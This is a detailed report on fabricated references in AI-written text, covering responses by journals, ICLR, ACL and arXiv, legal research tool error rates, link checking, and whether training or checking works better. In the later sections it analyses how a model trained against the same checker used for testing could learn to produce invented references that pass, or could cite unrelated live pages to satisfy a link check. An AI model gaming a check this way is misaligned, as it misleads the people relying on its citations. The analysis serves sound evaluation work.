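At the time of the *Lancet* audit, publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the 2,810 affected papers. Review before publication doesn't reliably catch fabricated references. Zhao and colleagues followed 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references to their published versions, and estimated that 85.3% of the fabricated references remained.

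The *Lancet* team wants journals to check references automatically before peer review and to screen papers they have already published. The calculation above suggests that screening published papers would be much harder, because most of them date from years when fabricated references were rarest.

Conferences have acted faster. In 2026, ICLR's programme chairs used an automated system that extracted references from each submission and searched for them in several databases and on the web. They report that it had a "significant false positive rate" but give no figure. It flagged, for example, references in which authors had translated a paper's title into English. Area chairs, who oversee the reviews of a group of papers, checked the flags first, and the programme chairs then rechecked them all. At least three people looked at each flagged paper.

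ICLR desk-rejected (turned down without completing the review) every paper with a confirmed fabricated reference, and let authors appeal. It desk-rejected 779 submissions (4%), including some for other violations. GPTZero had earlier reported confirmed fabrications in 50 of 300 ICLR submissions (17%). These figures are hard to reconcile unless the 300 were unusually suspect, the conference missed many cases, or many of the affected papers were among the 5,042 that authors withdrew.

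ACL ran its check much later, on the final versions of papers it had already accepted for 2026. An automated system flagged references, and senior organisers confirmed by hand that they did not exist. The conference then rejected more than 100 accepted papers, and its executive decided that they must go through the normal resubmission process. The four programme chairs did not name the system. One of them, David Jurgens, wrote HalRef, which flagged 75% of genuine references in Badalova and Mayr's trial. If ACL's system made errors as often as HalRef, the hand check was essential.

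Sakai and colleagues, whose audit appeared in the same conference's proceedings, argue against immediate penalties because an author may have copied a fabricated entry from Google Scholar or a reference manager without using a language model. They would prefer conferences to agree on preventive measures and give authors a checker to use before submitting.

EMNLP 2026 chose a stricter rule, under which a paper with any unverifiable reference may be desk-rejected and all its authors may become ineligible to submit to EMNLP in 2026 and 2027. GPTZero announced that its checker would scan every reference in every submission and that senior members of the programme committee would verify the flags. This standard is risky because a genuine work that no database lists could count as unverifiable. GPTZero's checker also wrongly flagged 47% of the genuine references in CiteAudit's real-world test.

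NeurIPS responded more leniently to GPTZero's findings. *Machine learning research is not serious research* (2026), an essay on a Columbia University statistics blog, interprets the board's statement as a sign that the board was unsure what to do. The essay discusses several options, including retracting the 53 papers and letting their authors correct them.

### arXiv's one-year ban

In May 2026, Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's computer-science section, announced a penalty for authors who submit unchecked output from a language model. After a single offence, arXiv will ban them for a year and then accept their papers only if a reputable peer-reviewed venue has accepted them first. The penalty requires "incontrovertible evidence", and Dietterich's examples include fabricated references and chatbot remarks left in the text, according to 404 Media, a technology news site. A moderator must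 flag the paper, a section chair must confirm the evidence, and authors can appeal, according to ETV Bharat (2026).

Dietterich argues that such evidence means "we can't trust anything in the paper". Zhao and colleagues provide some support for this. They found that manuscripts rejected by arXiv's moderators had 4.5 times the fabrication rate of accepted ones, even though moderators do not systematically check references. Papers with fabricated references therefore seem more likely to have other faults. But most affected papers contain only a few, so one fabricated reference is much weaker evidence against a paper than a list full of them.

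Futurism's *Academics in Meltdown Now That They're Responsible for AI Hallucinations* (2026) collects objections from researchers. James Miller, an economist at Smith College, asked how an author could verify a citation in a language or technical field that only a coauthor understands. This is a good objection to holding every author responsible for unsupported citations, but a weaker one for fabricated citations, since anyone can look up a title without understanding the paper. Luca Ambrogioni of the Donders Institute argued that the rule is too strict for a single careless mistake, because the peer-review requirement never expires.

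The ban also depends on someone noticing that a reference is fabricated. Using data from before the ban, Zhao and colleagues estimated that 78.8% of fabricated references submitted to arXiv got past its moderators.

In October 2026, arXiv limited each author to two submissions a month, according to 澎湃新闻 (2026), a Chinese news outlet citing an article in *Nature*. arXiv's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, blamed the surge in papers mainly on AI tools. The server still received 42,000 new papers that month, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). Moderators therefore have more to read, but these figures don't measure whether the threat of a ban has made authors check their references.

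### Courts

Court filings get a kind of screening that most papers do not, because opposing lawyers have a strong reason to look up each case. In *Mata v. Avianca*, the standard example, a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 in 2023 over a brief that cited decisions invented by ChatGPT. The judge punished them partly because they kept defending the decisions after the court questioned whether they existed. Zhao and colleagues cite a more recent incident, reported by the *New York Times* in April 2026, in which a leading law firm attributed errors in a court filing to AI hallucinations.

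### The risk to honest authors

Kim and colleagues describe every flag as an accusation against a named author, and most honest authors would face one. If the checker's errors are independent, the two-stage design would wrongly flag at least one reference in 79% of papers with 42 genuine references. Opus 4.7 from memory would do so in 99.9%. A conference therefore cannot treat a flag as evidence of misconduct, or even as a good reason to email the authors.

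Human review removes most of these errors but not all. At ICLR's scale and a 2% base rate, the two-stage design would raise about 29,000 wrong flags. If reviewers confirmed one in a hundred of these, they would wrongly report fabricated references in up to 290 sound papers. Having three reviewers helps less than it might seem to, because all three may search the same databases and miss the same obscure book.

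The consequences of an error also differ greatly between institutions. An author wrongly flagged before submission loses a few minutes, while one wrongly rejected by a conference may lose months. A wrongful arXiv ban would bar an author from submitting for a year and leave a lasting restriction on later papers. Stricter penalties should require stronger evidence, and a failed search is weak evidence. A link that opens a different paper, or a named journal issue that does not contain the article, is much stronger evidence.

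Before a decision, authors need to see the exact entry and the reason it was flagged, and have a chance to supply the cited work. ICLR and arXiv allow appeals, but only after the decision, when a conference deadline may already have passed. Kim and colleagues recommend that a reference missing from only one database go to a person for review instead of being flagged. Reviewers should also separate inaccurate references from fabricated ones, since a wrong venue or a missing coauthor usually needs only a correction.

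Databases may also become less reliable as evidence. Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of Google Scholar entries that match no real publication and exist only because papers cite them. A checker that accepts any Google Scholar entry would pass such a reference as genuine. An honest author could also copy one of these entries and face a penalty for it.

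## Checking references before the answer is shown

Screening a finished paper for fabricated references can lead to an accusation against its author. A developer can avoid this by dealing with bad references before the answer is shown, when removing one harms nobody's reputation. The developer can restrict the model to citing documents it has retrieved, or let it write references freely, then check them and replace the ones that fail.

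### Citing only retrieved documents

Suppose someone asks how a program can process text without first splitting it into words, and a search returns three papers, including the Canine paper by Clark and colleagues. A strict system would then work like this:

1. A program numbers the three papers and adds their text to the prompt.
2. The model writes its answer and puts a paper's number after each claim.
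3. The program deletes any number that is not on the list.
4. For each number that remains, the program prints the title, authors and link from the stored record.

When the model cites documents by number, it never writes out a reference, so it cannot invent a title or a coauthor. Sim, Pala and colleagues (2025) use this method in *Lessons from Training Grounded LLMs with Verifiable Rewards* and also train the model to cite the documents correctly.

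The guarantee depends on the last two steps. If the model writes the link or title itself, it can still do so from memory, even after a successful search. WebGPT, a research system that OpenAI described in 2022, collected references only from pages it had visited, so it could not invent an address. Delip Rao, Eric Wong and Chris Callison-Burch of the University of Pennsylvania argue in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* that commercial products may be less strict. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all return data on the pages a search found, separately from the answer's text. A developer can compare the model's links with that list and delete any that are not on it.

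Even the strict version guarantees only that a record exists. The record may be false, like the Google Scholar entries that Zhao and colleagues traced to citations of papers nobody wrote. The model can also mention a paper or court case in its prose without giving a number, and the program will not check it.

A paper with a valid number may still not support the claim, so some systems link each claim to a passage. GopherCite, another 2022 research system, had to quote its documents word for word, so a program can check each quotation by searching for it. According to Rao and colleagues, its answers were plausible and supported 80% of the time on one set of questions.

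A model may also write a claim from memory and then attach a document that looks similar to the claim. Rao and colleagues cite an estimate by Wallat and colleagues that up to 57% of citations in retrieval systems arise this way. Such a citation can still be correct, even though the model did not base the claim on the document.

### Error rates in legal research tools

LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, the two largest legal research companies in the United States, sell tools that search their own databases before answering. LexisNexis promised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations", and a Thomson Reuters executive said that retrieval cut hallucinations "to nearly zero". Magesh, Surani and colleagues tested three of the tools on 202 legal questions in spring 2024. Their paper, *Hallucination-Free?* (2024), reports that neither company published evidence for these figures. A law journal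 published the peer-reviewed version in 2025.

Magesh and colleagues counted an answer as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support the claim. They counted an answer as incomplete if the tool declined to answer or did not cite sources for its main claims. The last column of the table leaves out incomplete answers.

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, among complete answers |
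|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% | 46% |

GPT-4 hallucinated in 43% of its answers when it had no documents to search. Ask Practical Law AI matches Lexis+ AI in the fourth column only because it answered so few questions fully. It searches about 90,000 guides by Thomson Reuters's own lawyers instead of the full body of case law, so it often had nothing suitable to cite. This is a drawback of restricting citations to a small collection.

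These percentages are not rates of fabricated references, and Magesh and colleagues give no separate figure for invented cases. They print 20 examples of hallucinated answers, none of which cites an invented case. The closest is Westlaw's description of a nonexistent paragraph in the federal bankruptcy rules. More often, the tool cited a real case but got its meaning wrong. According to one Westlaw answer, the Supreme Court established a rule about loan collateral in *Robers v. United States*, but the court had held the opposite.

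A real citation can make a false answer harder to spot. In another exchange, the researchers asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional, and it offered a real case that another judge had decided.

The researchers chose the 20 examples, so these cannot show how rare invented cases were. The pattern does fit a document-bound system, which should prevent most inventions but not misreadings. Some inventions may still have got through, since Magesh and colleagues mention a 2024 report of Lexis+ AI citing cases "decided" in 2025.

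The two main tools failed for different reasons. Poor retrieval contributed to 47% of the hallucinated answers from Lexis+ AI and 20% of those from Westlaw, while reasoning errors contributed to 28% and 61%, respectively. (An answer could have several causes.) Better search would therefore have helped Lexis+ AI more. Westlaw often found useful documents but misread them, and restricting the sources can't prevent that.

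Westlaw also repeated points from overruled cases without citing the cases. Magesh and colleagues suspect that it added citations after writing the answer and suppressed any that its database marked as bad law. If so, the filter removed the citations that could have alerted readers to the false claims still in the answer.

The questions were deliberately difficult, so the rates probably overstate the errors in routine use. The grading was fairly consistent. A second reader gave the same overall verdict on 85% of a sample.

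### Later tests of legal tools

LLRX's *Tracking hallucination marketing claims from legal tech vendors* (2026) dismisses the Stanford-led study as outdated. This objection to the study's percentages is fair because the companies have replaced or revised the products. But the later tests do not give new percentages for the same companies.

The largest of these comes from Vals AI, a benchmarking company, which put 200 questions about United States law to three smaller legal tools and ChatGPT (*VLAIR*, 2025). The legal tools answered 78–81% accurately, ChatGPT with web search 80%, and lawyers without AI 69%, according to LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026). The market leaders did not take part (Legal IT Insider, *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out*). The accuracy scores also don't separate invented cases from other mistakes.

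The LLRX article also describes a randomized trial with 127 law students. Students who used Vincent AI, a legal tool with retrieval, had about as many hallucinations in their work as students without AI, while those who used OpenAI's o1-preview, which had no retrieval, had more. The trial is better evidence that retrieval itself helps, though the tools date from late 2024.

Errors from the newer products still reach court. In April 2026, a court found errors in a brief prepared with CoCounsel, Westlaw's newer assistant, according to beSpacific's *"Hallucinations" by West and Lexis AI?*. We can't tell from one brief how often this happens.

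### Telling a dead link from an invented one

Retrieval on the open web is harder to control than retrieval from a legal database, because pages move and disappear. A link that fails may be an invention, or it may lead to a page that has since gone offline. Rao and colleagues separated the two in three steps:

1. A program requests the page. If the page loads, the link is live.
2. If the site returns an error or does not respond, the link is "non-resolving". The program makes an exception for the error code 403, "forbidden", because publishers often send it to automated visitors.
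3. The program looks up each non-resolving link in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of web pages. If the archive has a copy from any date, the page once existed. If it has none, the program classes the address as invented.

Rao and colleagues call their counts of invented addresses a lower bound, but the method can overcount as well as undercount. Many real pages have never been in the archive, so the program counts a dead link to one of them as invented. Some sites return their home page for an invented address, and the program then counts the link as live.

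### Invented addresses in ten systems

They applied the test to answers that another team had collected for DRBench, a set of 100 research questions in Chinese and English. The answers came from eight models with web search and two deep research agents, which search repeatedly and write long reports.

| System | Links | Invented | Dead but archived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 641 | 3.0% | 4.8% |
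| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1,735 | 3.2% | 5.2% |
| OpenAI deep research | 4,121 | 3.5% | 6.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2,433 | 4.6% | 0.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1,609 | 4.8% | 1.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 336 | 5.4% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 296 | 7.4% | 0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 402 | 8.7% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 387 | 8.8% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro deep research | 11,309 | 13.3% | 5.2% |

In Rao and colleagues' pooled data, the two deep research agents invented 10.7% of their links and the eight search models invented 4.8%. Google's agent supplied 73% of the agents' links, so the agents' figure mostly reflects that one product. OpenAI's agent invented a smaller share than six of the eight search models. The comparison is therefore weak evidence that deep research itself leads to more invented links.

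The number of links matters to a reader as well as the rate of invention. Google's agent gave about 113 links per report on average, about 15 of them invented. OpenAI's gave about 41, with one or two invented. Rao and colleagues suggest that Google's agent may blend the addresses of several retrieved pages into a new one, and that OpenAI's may be limited to pages it visited, but they could not inspect either system to check.

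The last column of the table shows that the archive had no copy of any of the roughly 109 failing links the four GPT models produced between them. If the models had copied these links from an ageing search index, the archive should have had some of the dead pages, as it did for Claude. The GPT models probably wrote at least some addresses without copying them from a search result.

A second test used ExpertQA, a set of questions written by specialists in 32 fields. Of 168,021 links from three newer models, 8.2% did not resolve. Across fields, the rate ranged from 5.4% in business to 11.4% in theology, and for Claude Sonnet 4.5 it reached 17.4% in medicine. Rao and colleagues did not report how many of the broken links the models had invented. They took the links from the search data that each developer's system returns, so many may have been dead links from search results. A rule limiting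 a model to retrieved pages would not remove those.

### Letting the model correct its own links

Rao and colleagues then turned the link test into a small program called urlhealth and let three models use it while answering 435 of the ExpertQA questions. The program labels each link live, dead (a "not found" error with an archived copy), likely hallucinated (the same error without a copy) or unknown. The models could replace bad links and check again, over several rounds. Claude and GPT-5.1 searched and checked within the same turn. Google's interface did not allow this, so Gemini wrote its answer first and checked it in a second turn.

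| | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-resolving without the tool | 16.0% | 6.1% | 4.9% |
| Non-resolving with the tool | 0.6% | 0.1% | 0.8% |
| Unknown, with the tool | 19.7% | 10.3% | 20.2% |
| Live, with the tool | 78.0% | 88.9% | 79.3% |
| Average rounds | 2.5 | 1.6 | 4.1 |
| Most rounds for one question | 6 | 2 | 8 |

The drop is large for all three models, but its exact size is uncertain. In the detailed results, links labelled dead or likely hallucinated total 2.4% for GPT-5.1, 0.7% for Gemini and 0.5% for Claude. These totals do not match the second row, and Rao and colleagues do not explain why. The detailed figures may include links that a model proposed and later replaced, but that would not explain why Claude's total is lower than its rate in the second row. Using the detailed figures, the failure rate falls by a factor of about 7 to 10 instead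 of 6 to 79.

The models also need to act on the results. In an earlier trial, the much smaller GPT-5-nano called the tool but kept proposing links that the tool had flagged. In its answers, 7.5% of links still didn't resolve, and 48 invented addresses remained after up to 14 rounds of correction. A developer who uses a small model to save money would do better to have a program delete the failed links.

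### Links that nobody could classify

The headline rates leave out the unknown links, which made up between a tenth and a fifth of the total. Rao and colleagues took 600 unknown links from the test without the tool, opened them in a real browser, and judged 11% to be dead. If the same share of unknown links were dead after correction, Gemini's failure rate would rise by about one percentage point to roughly 1.2%, and the rates for GPT-5.1 and Claude would each rise by about two points to roughly 3%. These rates would still be lower than before correction, but not below 1%.

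Even that figure may be too low. The browser displayed the page for only 16% of the 383 audited links that had returned a 403 error. Almost all the others led to a paywall or a test for automated visitors, and Rao and colleagues counted these as working because the site was clearly running. But a site may show the same barrier for an address that does not exist.

This weakness affects academic references most, since many of the blocked links pointed to publishers such as ScienceDirect. Looking up a journal article's DOI and comparing the title and authors would be a better test. It would also cover printed books and other works without a web address, which urlhealth ignores.

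### Live links that do not support the claim

The experiment measured whether links worked, not whether the pages supported the answers. A model told that a link is dead can pass the check by citing any live page on the same subject. Like Goyal's reward, the correction could therefore replace invented references with real pages that do not support the answer. Rao and colleagues did not check how often this happened.

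Other results suggest that citing pages that don't support the claim could be common. Rao and colleagues cite DRBench's own evaluation, in which the cited page supported the claim for 78% of citations from OpenAI's deep research agent and 94% from Claude with search. Adding a support check to the loop would help, but such checks also make many errors. Even finding the right source is difficult. In *CiteGuard*, Choi, Guo and colleagues (2025) report 68.1% accuracy for their best search agent and 69.2% for people.

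### Fewer sources and a longer wait

A model can also lower its failure rate by citing less. GPT-5.1 gave 46.4 links per question in the full ExpertQA test and 11.1 with the tool. Claude's count fell from 28.3 to 18.4, and Gemini's from 10.7 to 9.7.

These figures probably exaggerate the loss. The first number in each pair comes from the search data, which can include pages the model found but did not cite, while the second counts links the model proposed. The full test also covered more questions. Gemini's small decrease at least suggests that a model can remove most dead links without losing many sources. For GPT-5.1, we can't tell from the data how much of the decrease came from correction. With the tool, the models still gave 8.6 to 14.6 live links per question, which is plenty for most answers.

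Rao and colleagues report the number of correction rounds but not their time or cost. The link requests can run in parallel, so most of the delay probably comes from the model's extra turns. If each round took ten seconds, checking would take about 16 seconds on average for Gemini and 41 for Claude, with a worst case of 80. That would add little to the time a deep research report takes, but it is a long wait for a chat reply. The developer also has to hold back the answer until the last round ends, whereas chatbots usually display text as the model writes it.

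A single check is faster because the program tests every link once and deletes the ones that fail, and the model writes no replacements. But this can leave a claim with no source, much as Westlaw's filter seems to have done with overruled cases. Marking the claim as unsourced, or removing it along with the link, would be safer.

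## Comparing training, checking and both together

When a program deletes every reference that a checker flags, the quality of the remaining list depends on how many of the original references were fabricated and how accurate the checker is. Training changes the original list. A short formula combines the number of fabricated references with the checker's accuracy, so training, checking and both together can be compared on the same answers.

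### What is left after a checker

Suppose an answer has F fabricated references and R genuine ones. A checker with detection rate d and false-positive rate f leaves F(1 − d) fabricated references and R(1 − f) genuine ones, so:

odds after checking = odds before checking × (1 − d) ÷ (1 − f)

The odds are the number of fabricated references for each genuine one, so odds of 3 mean that three quarters of the list is fabricated.

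The comparison starts with the references produced by Goyal's medical model. Before training, its average answer had about 6.2 fabricated references and 1.05 genuine ones, so the odds that a reference was fabricated were 5.9 to 1. The best trained version averaged 5.9 and 1.8, or odds of 3.3 to 1. The error rates for checking come from the HALLMARK test by Kim and colleagues. Claude Opus 4.7, judging from memory, caught 90.6% of faulty references and wrongly flagged 15.4% of genuine ones, so removing the references it flags multiplies the odds by 0.094 ÷ 0.846, or 0.11. The two-stage design (rules, then Claude Sonnet 4.6) caught 99.0% and wrongly flagged 3.7%, which multiplies the odds by about 0.01.

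| Model and checker | Fabricated per answer | Genuine per answer | Share fabricated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, no checker | 6.19 | 1.05 | 86% |
| Trained, no checker | 5.91 | 1.79 | 77% |
| Untrained, Opus 4.7 | 0.58 | 0.89 | 40% |
| Trained, Opus 4.7 | 0.56 | 1.52 | 27% |
| Untrained, two-stage | 0.06 | 1.01 | 6% |
| Trained, two-stage | 0.06 | 1.73 | 3% |

Training cut the odds of fabrication by a factor of 1.8. Checking with Opus 4.7 would cut them by a factor of 9, and the two-stage design would cut them by a factor of almost 100. If the developer can choose only one, a checker is clearly better than training for this model.

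A checker can only delete references, so even a perfect one can't leave the untrained model with more than 1.05 genuine references per answer. Training raised that number by 70%. A perfect checker would also leave 39% of the untrained model's answers with no references, compared with 28% after training.

In the untrained Llama 3.1 70B's list, 68.5% of the references were fabricated. Filtering that list with Opus 4.7 would leave 19% of the remaining references fabricated, while the two-stage design would leave 2%.

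When a model rarely fabricates, deleting flagged references can do more harm than good. Claude Sonnet 4.5 fabricated about 13% of its references in the biomedical test by Topaz and colleagues. Out of 100 such references, Opus 4.7 would delete about 12 fabricated ones and 13 genuine ones, leaving a list that is 98% genuine. Deletion removes more genuine references than fabricated ones whenever the fabricated share is below f ÷ (d + f), where d is the fraction of fabricated references deleted and f is the fraction of genuine ones deleted. This threshold is 14.5% for Opus 4.7 and 3.6% for the two-stage design.

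### Error rates from a different test

These results are only as reliable as the borrowed error rates. HALLMARK consists mostly of machine-learning references with many kinds of deliberate error, while Goyal's model wrote medical references and mostly invented them. Kim and colleagues made a supplement that matches more closely, using the ChatGPT references that Walters and Wilder had checked by hand. It has 341 references to journal articles on 42 topics. 172 of the references are genuine, 139 are invented and 30 are real works with a wrong title, author list or journal.

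The next table applies the supplement's error rates to Goyal's model. The detection rate covers both inventions and inaccurate references.

| Checker | Detection rate | False-positive rate | Untrained: share fabricated | Trained: share fabricated | Trained: genuine left per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, from memory | 29.0% | 2.9% | 81% | 71% | 1.74 |
| GPT-5.1, from memory | 84.6% | 28.5% | 56% | 41% | 1.28 |
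| Qwen3-235B, from memory | 97.6% | 86.0% | 50% | 36% | 0.25 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, from memory | 86.5% | 5.8% | 46% | 32% | 1.69 |
| bibtex-updater (rules only) | 92.9% | 7.6% | 31% | 20% | 1.66 |
| GPT-5.1 with bibtex-updater as a tool | 97.5% | 4.5% | 13% | 8% | 1.71 |

The fabricated share alone can be misleading. Qwen3-235B would leave a list with a smaller fabricated share than GPT-5.1 does from memory, but only by deleting almost every reference, including six of every seven genuine ones.

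The table probably understates how well bibtex-updater would do on purely invented references. It caught all 139 of them, and its 12 misses were all real works with wrong authors or titles. But a tool with a true miss rate of about 2% could also catch all 139. At that rate, if most references were false, as in the untrained model's list, up to 12% of those that passed the check would be fabricated.

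The same checker can perform very differently on another set of references. GPT-5.1 with bibtex-updater as a tool wrongly flagged 47.0% of genuine references in the main HALLMARK test and 4.5% in the supplement. Kim and colleagues think this is because the genuine articles in the supplement are well indexed, so the tool confirms them and the model rarely has to interpret a partial match.

The estimates also depend on the date of the test. In May 2026, Opus 4.7 caught 75.2% of HALLMARK's faulty references and wrongly flagged 7.2% of the genuine ones. At those rates, 61% of the untrained model's references that passed the check would be fabricated, as would 47% of the trained model's, compared with the 40% and 27% calculated from the September results.

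The formula also assumes that training doesn't change how easy the remaining fabrications are to detect, but it might. In the supplement, bibtex-updater caught 99% of GPT-3.5's faulty references but 84% of GPT-4's, and Sonnet 4.6 caught 94% and 58%, respectively. GPT-4 invented fewer papers, and more of its errors were wrong authors on real papers. Goyal's trained model also gave far fewer DOIs, which removed one of the clues a checker can use.

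A small drop in detection would cancel the effect of training on the fabricated share of references that survive checking. If Opus 4.7's detection rate fell from 90.6% to 83% on the trained model's references, that share would be no lower than for the untrained model. For the two-stage design, a fall from 99.0% to 98.2% would have the same effect. The trained model's answers would still contain more genuine references.

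### Costs

The developer does most of the work of training before release, while checking has to be repeated for every answer. The table compares Goyal's training with the two checkers for answers with 7.7 references each.

| Cost | Training | Opus 4.7 from memory | Two-stage design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | The model's developer | Whoever runs the checker | Whoever runs the checker |
| How often | Once for each model | Every answer | Every answer |
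| Computing | About 12.5 hours on one A100 | About 4 cents | About 2 cents |
| Delay for the user | None | About 2.4 seconds | About 10 seconds for most answers |
| Genuine references deleted | None, though famous papers may replace relevant ones | 0.28 per answer | 0.07 per answer |
| Human review | A sample before release | A sample, or every flag if an author could face a penalty | The same |
| Upkeep | Repeat for each new model | Retest when the provider changes the model | Retest, and maintain access to the databases |

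The prices and delays for checking are estimates based on Kim and colleagues' figures. Opus 4.7 costs about $5 per thousand references and Sonnet 4.6 with bibtex-updater about $13, at list prices and an assumed prompt length. In the two-stage run, the rules sent 237 of 1,119 references (21%) to Sonnet, somewhat more than the 14% that bibtex-updater left undecided on its own. If the price per reference is the same in that stage, the average is about $2.80 per thousand. The delays assume that the program checks all of an answer's references at once. Even then, about five in six answers would have at least one reference needing the slower stage.

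If an A100 rents for $2.50 an hour, Goyal's 750 training steps cost about $31, not counting failed runs or anyone's time. Checking a million answers a month would cost about $38,500 with Opus 4.7, or $22,000 with the two-stage design. It would also require looking up about three references a second around the clock. Semantic Scholar allowed Kim and colleagues only one request a second, so a service of that size would probably need its own copies of the databases.

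Database access needs maintenance as well. Semantic Scholar has cut back its free service since 2024, and OpenAlex began requiring an access key in early 2026, which disabled part of Kim and colleagues' test program.

The costs of training and checking are hard to compare directly because the two achieve different things. Training costs little per answer, but it left three quarters of the references fabricated, so a developer who trained this model would still have to pay for checking. A developer who cares mainly about cost would do better to reduce the number of references that need the expensive stage of checking.

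### The case for training

Training reduces fabrication even for the many people who will never run a checker. The *GhostCite* survey found that even researchers often copy references unchecked, and people who ask a chatbot a quick medical or legal question are unlikely to be more careful. The improvement also remains when someone downloads an open-weight model and runs it offline.

A checker built into a chatbot that the developer operates also protects people who would never run one themselves, but this protection doesn't extend to a downloaded model. A bigger problem is that training improved the model too little. With 77% fabricated, the trained model's references were still not safe to use without a check, and some users might trust them more if they heard that the developer had trained the model to cite real papers.

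Training can address a cause of fabrication. If it rewards the model for citing works that exist, or for leaving out works it doesn't know, the model may never write the false reference. A checker removes a false reference but leaves the sentence the model wrote to go with it.

The weak point of this argument is that it depends on the reward describing what the developer wants. Goyal's reward ignored relevance, and several rewards for abstention made models decline questions they could have answered correctly. Later training with another goal may also undo the reduction in fabrication. Goyal cites work by Li and Ng in which reinforcement learning for reasoning increased hallucination, so a developer would have to measure fabrication again after each stage of training.

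### The case for checking

A checker works on references from any model, including models its user can't retrain. Kim and colleagues had never tuned bibtex-updater on the humanities or social sciences, but it caught every invented article in the ChatGPT supplement. It also flagged 5.6% of the genuine articles in the social sciences and 12.3% in the natural sciences, but none in the humanities. The supplement leaves out books, book chapters and websites, which made up about a third of the original references and are harder to look up.

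People can also audit a checker's mistakes one at a time and fix the causes more directly than they can correct a trained model's memory of one paper. Kim and colleagues examined every wrong verdict on the supplement and found that their conversion program had dropped the last author from some references. This caused false alarms on genuine references and also made the tool appear to catch errors it would otherwise have missed. They fixed the program and scored the references again.

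This advantage is much smaller when the checker is itself a language model. When Kim and colleagues later reran Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 on the same inputs, the models repeated their earlier verdicts only 90% and 75% of the time, respectively. A rule-based checker keeps applying the same rules, although the databases may change.

The third advantage is that a checker can look up papers that appeared after the model's training ended, if its records are current. GPT-5.1's training data ends in September 2024, and from memory it wrongly flagged 56% of genuine papers from 2024 and 99% of those from 2025. But Crossref, OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar can take weeks or months to add a new preprint. The arXiv server lists preprints at once, but it doesn't help with the published versions.

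On balance, checking seems better for anyone who needs a reliable list now, because it reduces fabricated references much more than training does. Training makes the most sense where nobody will check the references, or where the model can produce so few real references that checking would leave nothing useful.

### Using one checker as both reward and test

A developer who has built a checker may want to use it to reward the model in training, filter its answers, and measure the result. But every reference that survives the filter has already passed the checker, so measuring with the same checker will give a fabrication rate of zero even if some of the references are fabricated.

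Training against a checker can make the checker less reliable, because the model can learn to produce fabrications that the checker accepts. Suppose a model gives ten references, two genuine and eight fabricated, and the checker accepts the two genuine ones and one fabricated one whose title is close to a real one. The score is 30%. If training leads the model to give two more of its fabricated references titles like that, the checker will accept five and the score will rise to 50%, though still only two are genuine. After filtering, three of the five references left are fabricated, compared with one of three before training.

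Goyal's checker has a blind spot of this kind. When a reference has no DOI, or the DOI look-up fails, it calculates:

score = (2 × title + authors) ÷ 3 + year bonus + 0.3 × journal

The similarities run from 0 to 100, and an exact match on the year adds 40. A reference passes if it scores at least 70 and its title is more than 70% similar to a real one. Suppose a real paper is called "Irritable bowel syndrome: a clinical review" and the model invents "Irritable bowel syndrome: a clinical update", with the same year and entirely different authors. The titles are 86% similar, so the invented reference scores at least 97 and passes.

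Medical titles often follow stock patterns like this one, and 86% of the trained model's references had no DOI, so most of them went through this comparison. There is no direct evidence that the model learned to exploit the comparison. But Goyal used the same checker for the reward and the test and reports no manual check of the trained model's references, so the published fall in fabrication doesn't rule out that kind of exploitation.

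Goyal argues that the usual warning about optimizing a reward too far does not directly apply here. That warning comes from work by Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton on rewards predicted by a trained model, whereas Goyal's checker follows fixed rules. Fixed rules prevent some problems, such as a reward model giving higher scores to a confident tone, but a model can still learn which false references the rules accept.

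The remedy is a second checker that makes different errors. It should compare authors strictly and match titles by a different method. Changing only the database may not be enough. Removing Semantic Scholar from Goyal's checker changed no verdicts in a small trial, so the same matching rule would probably repeat many of the same errors with another index.

Two language models can also miss the same faulty references. In HALLMARK, DeepSeek-V3.2 missed about 54 of 606 faulty references and Qwen3-235B missed about 85. Both models missed 30 of the same references, compared with about 8 expected if their errors were unrelated. Kim and colleagues found that models with similar false-positive rates tend to make the same mistakes, so a second model of the same kind adds less protection than its own detection rate suggests.

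A person should therefore check a random sample of the surviving references. If none of 300 is fabricated, the true fabrication rate is probably below 1%. Checking 300 takes 25 hours at five minutes each. Checking all 455 references that Goyal's checker accepted before training and at the best step would take about 38 hours and would show directly how much of the improvement was real.

### Arrangements for four kinds of user

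A model developer should use both training and checking, starting with search and a checker in any product that can go online, because these remove more fabricated references than training has so far. Training is still worthwhile because some people run the model without tools, and because it can make the model leave out low-confidence references. The developer should use one checker to compute the training reward and a different one for the final test, and have people check a sample. The developer should report the number of genuine references per answer as well as the fabricated share, because a model can lower that share by citing almost nothing.

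The maker of a research tool usually relies on another company's model and can't train it. The safest design is to have the model cite retrieved documents by number and have the tool print each reference from the stored record. If the tool also accepts references the model writes from memory, it should check them with rules first and send only those the rules can't settle to a language model. A capable model can then replace the references that fail, as Rao and colleagues showed for web links in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*. If the model is small, a program should delete them instead.

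The tool can mark some doubtful references as "not verified" instead of deleting them. If it does this for the 10% of references about which the checker is least confident, the false-positive rate on the rest falls from 15.4% to 9.8% for Opus 4.7 and from 16.1% to 11.9% for Sonnet 4.6. This works only if the checker tends to report lower confidence when it is wrong. DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3-235B typically reported 95% confidence whether they were right or wrong.

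A journal has to review every flag by hand, so Kim and colleagues recommend a checker with a low false-positive rate and a usable detection rate. They give their own tool, bibtex-updater, as an example. The journal should run the check before peer review, when authors can still supply a missing work.

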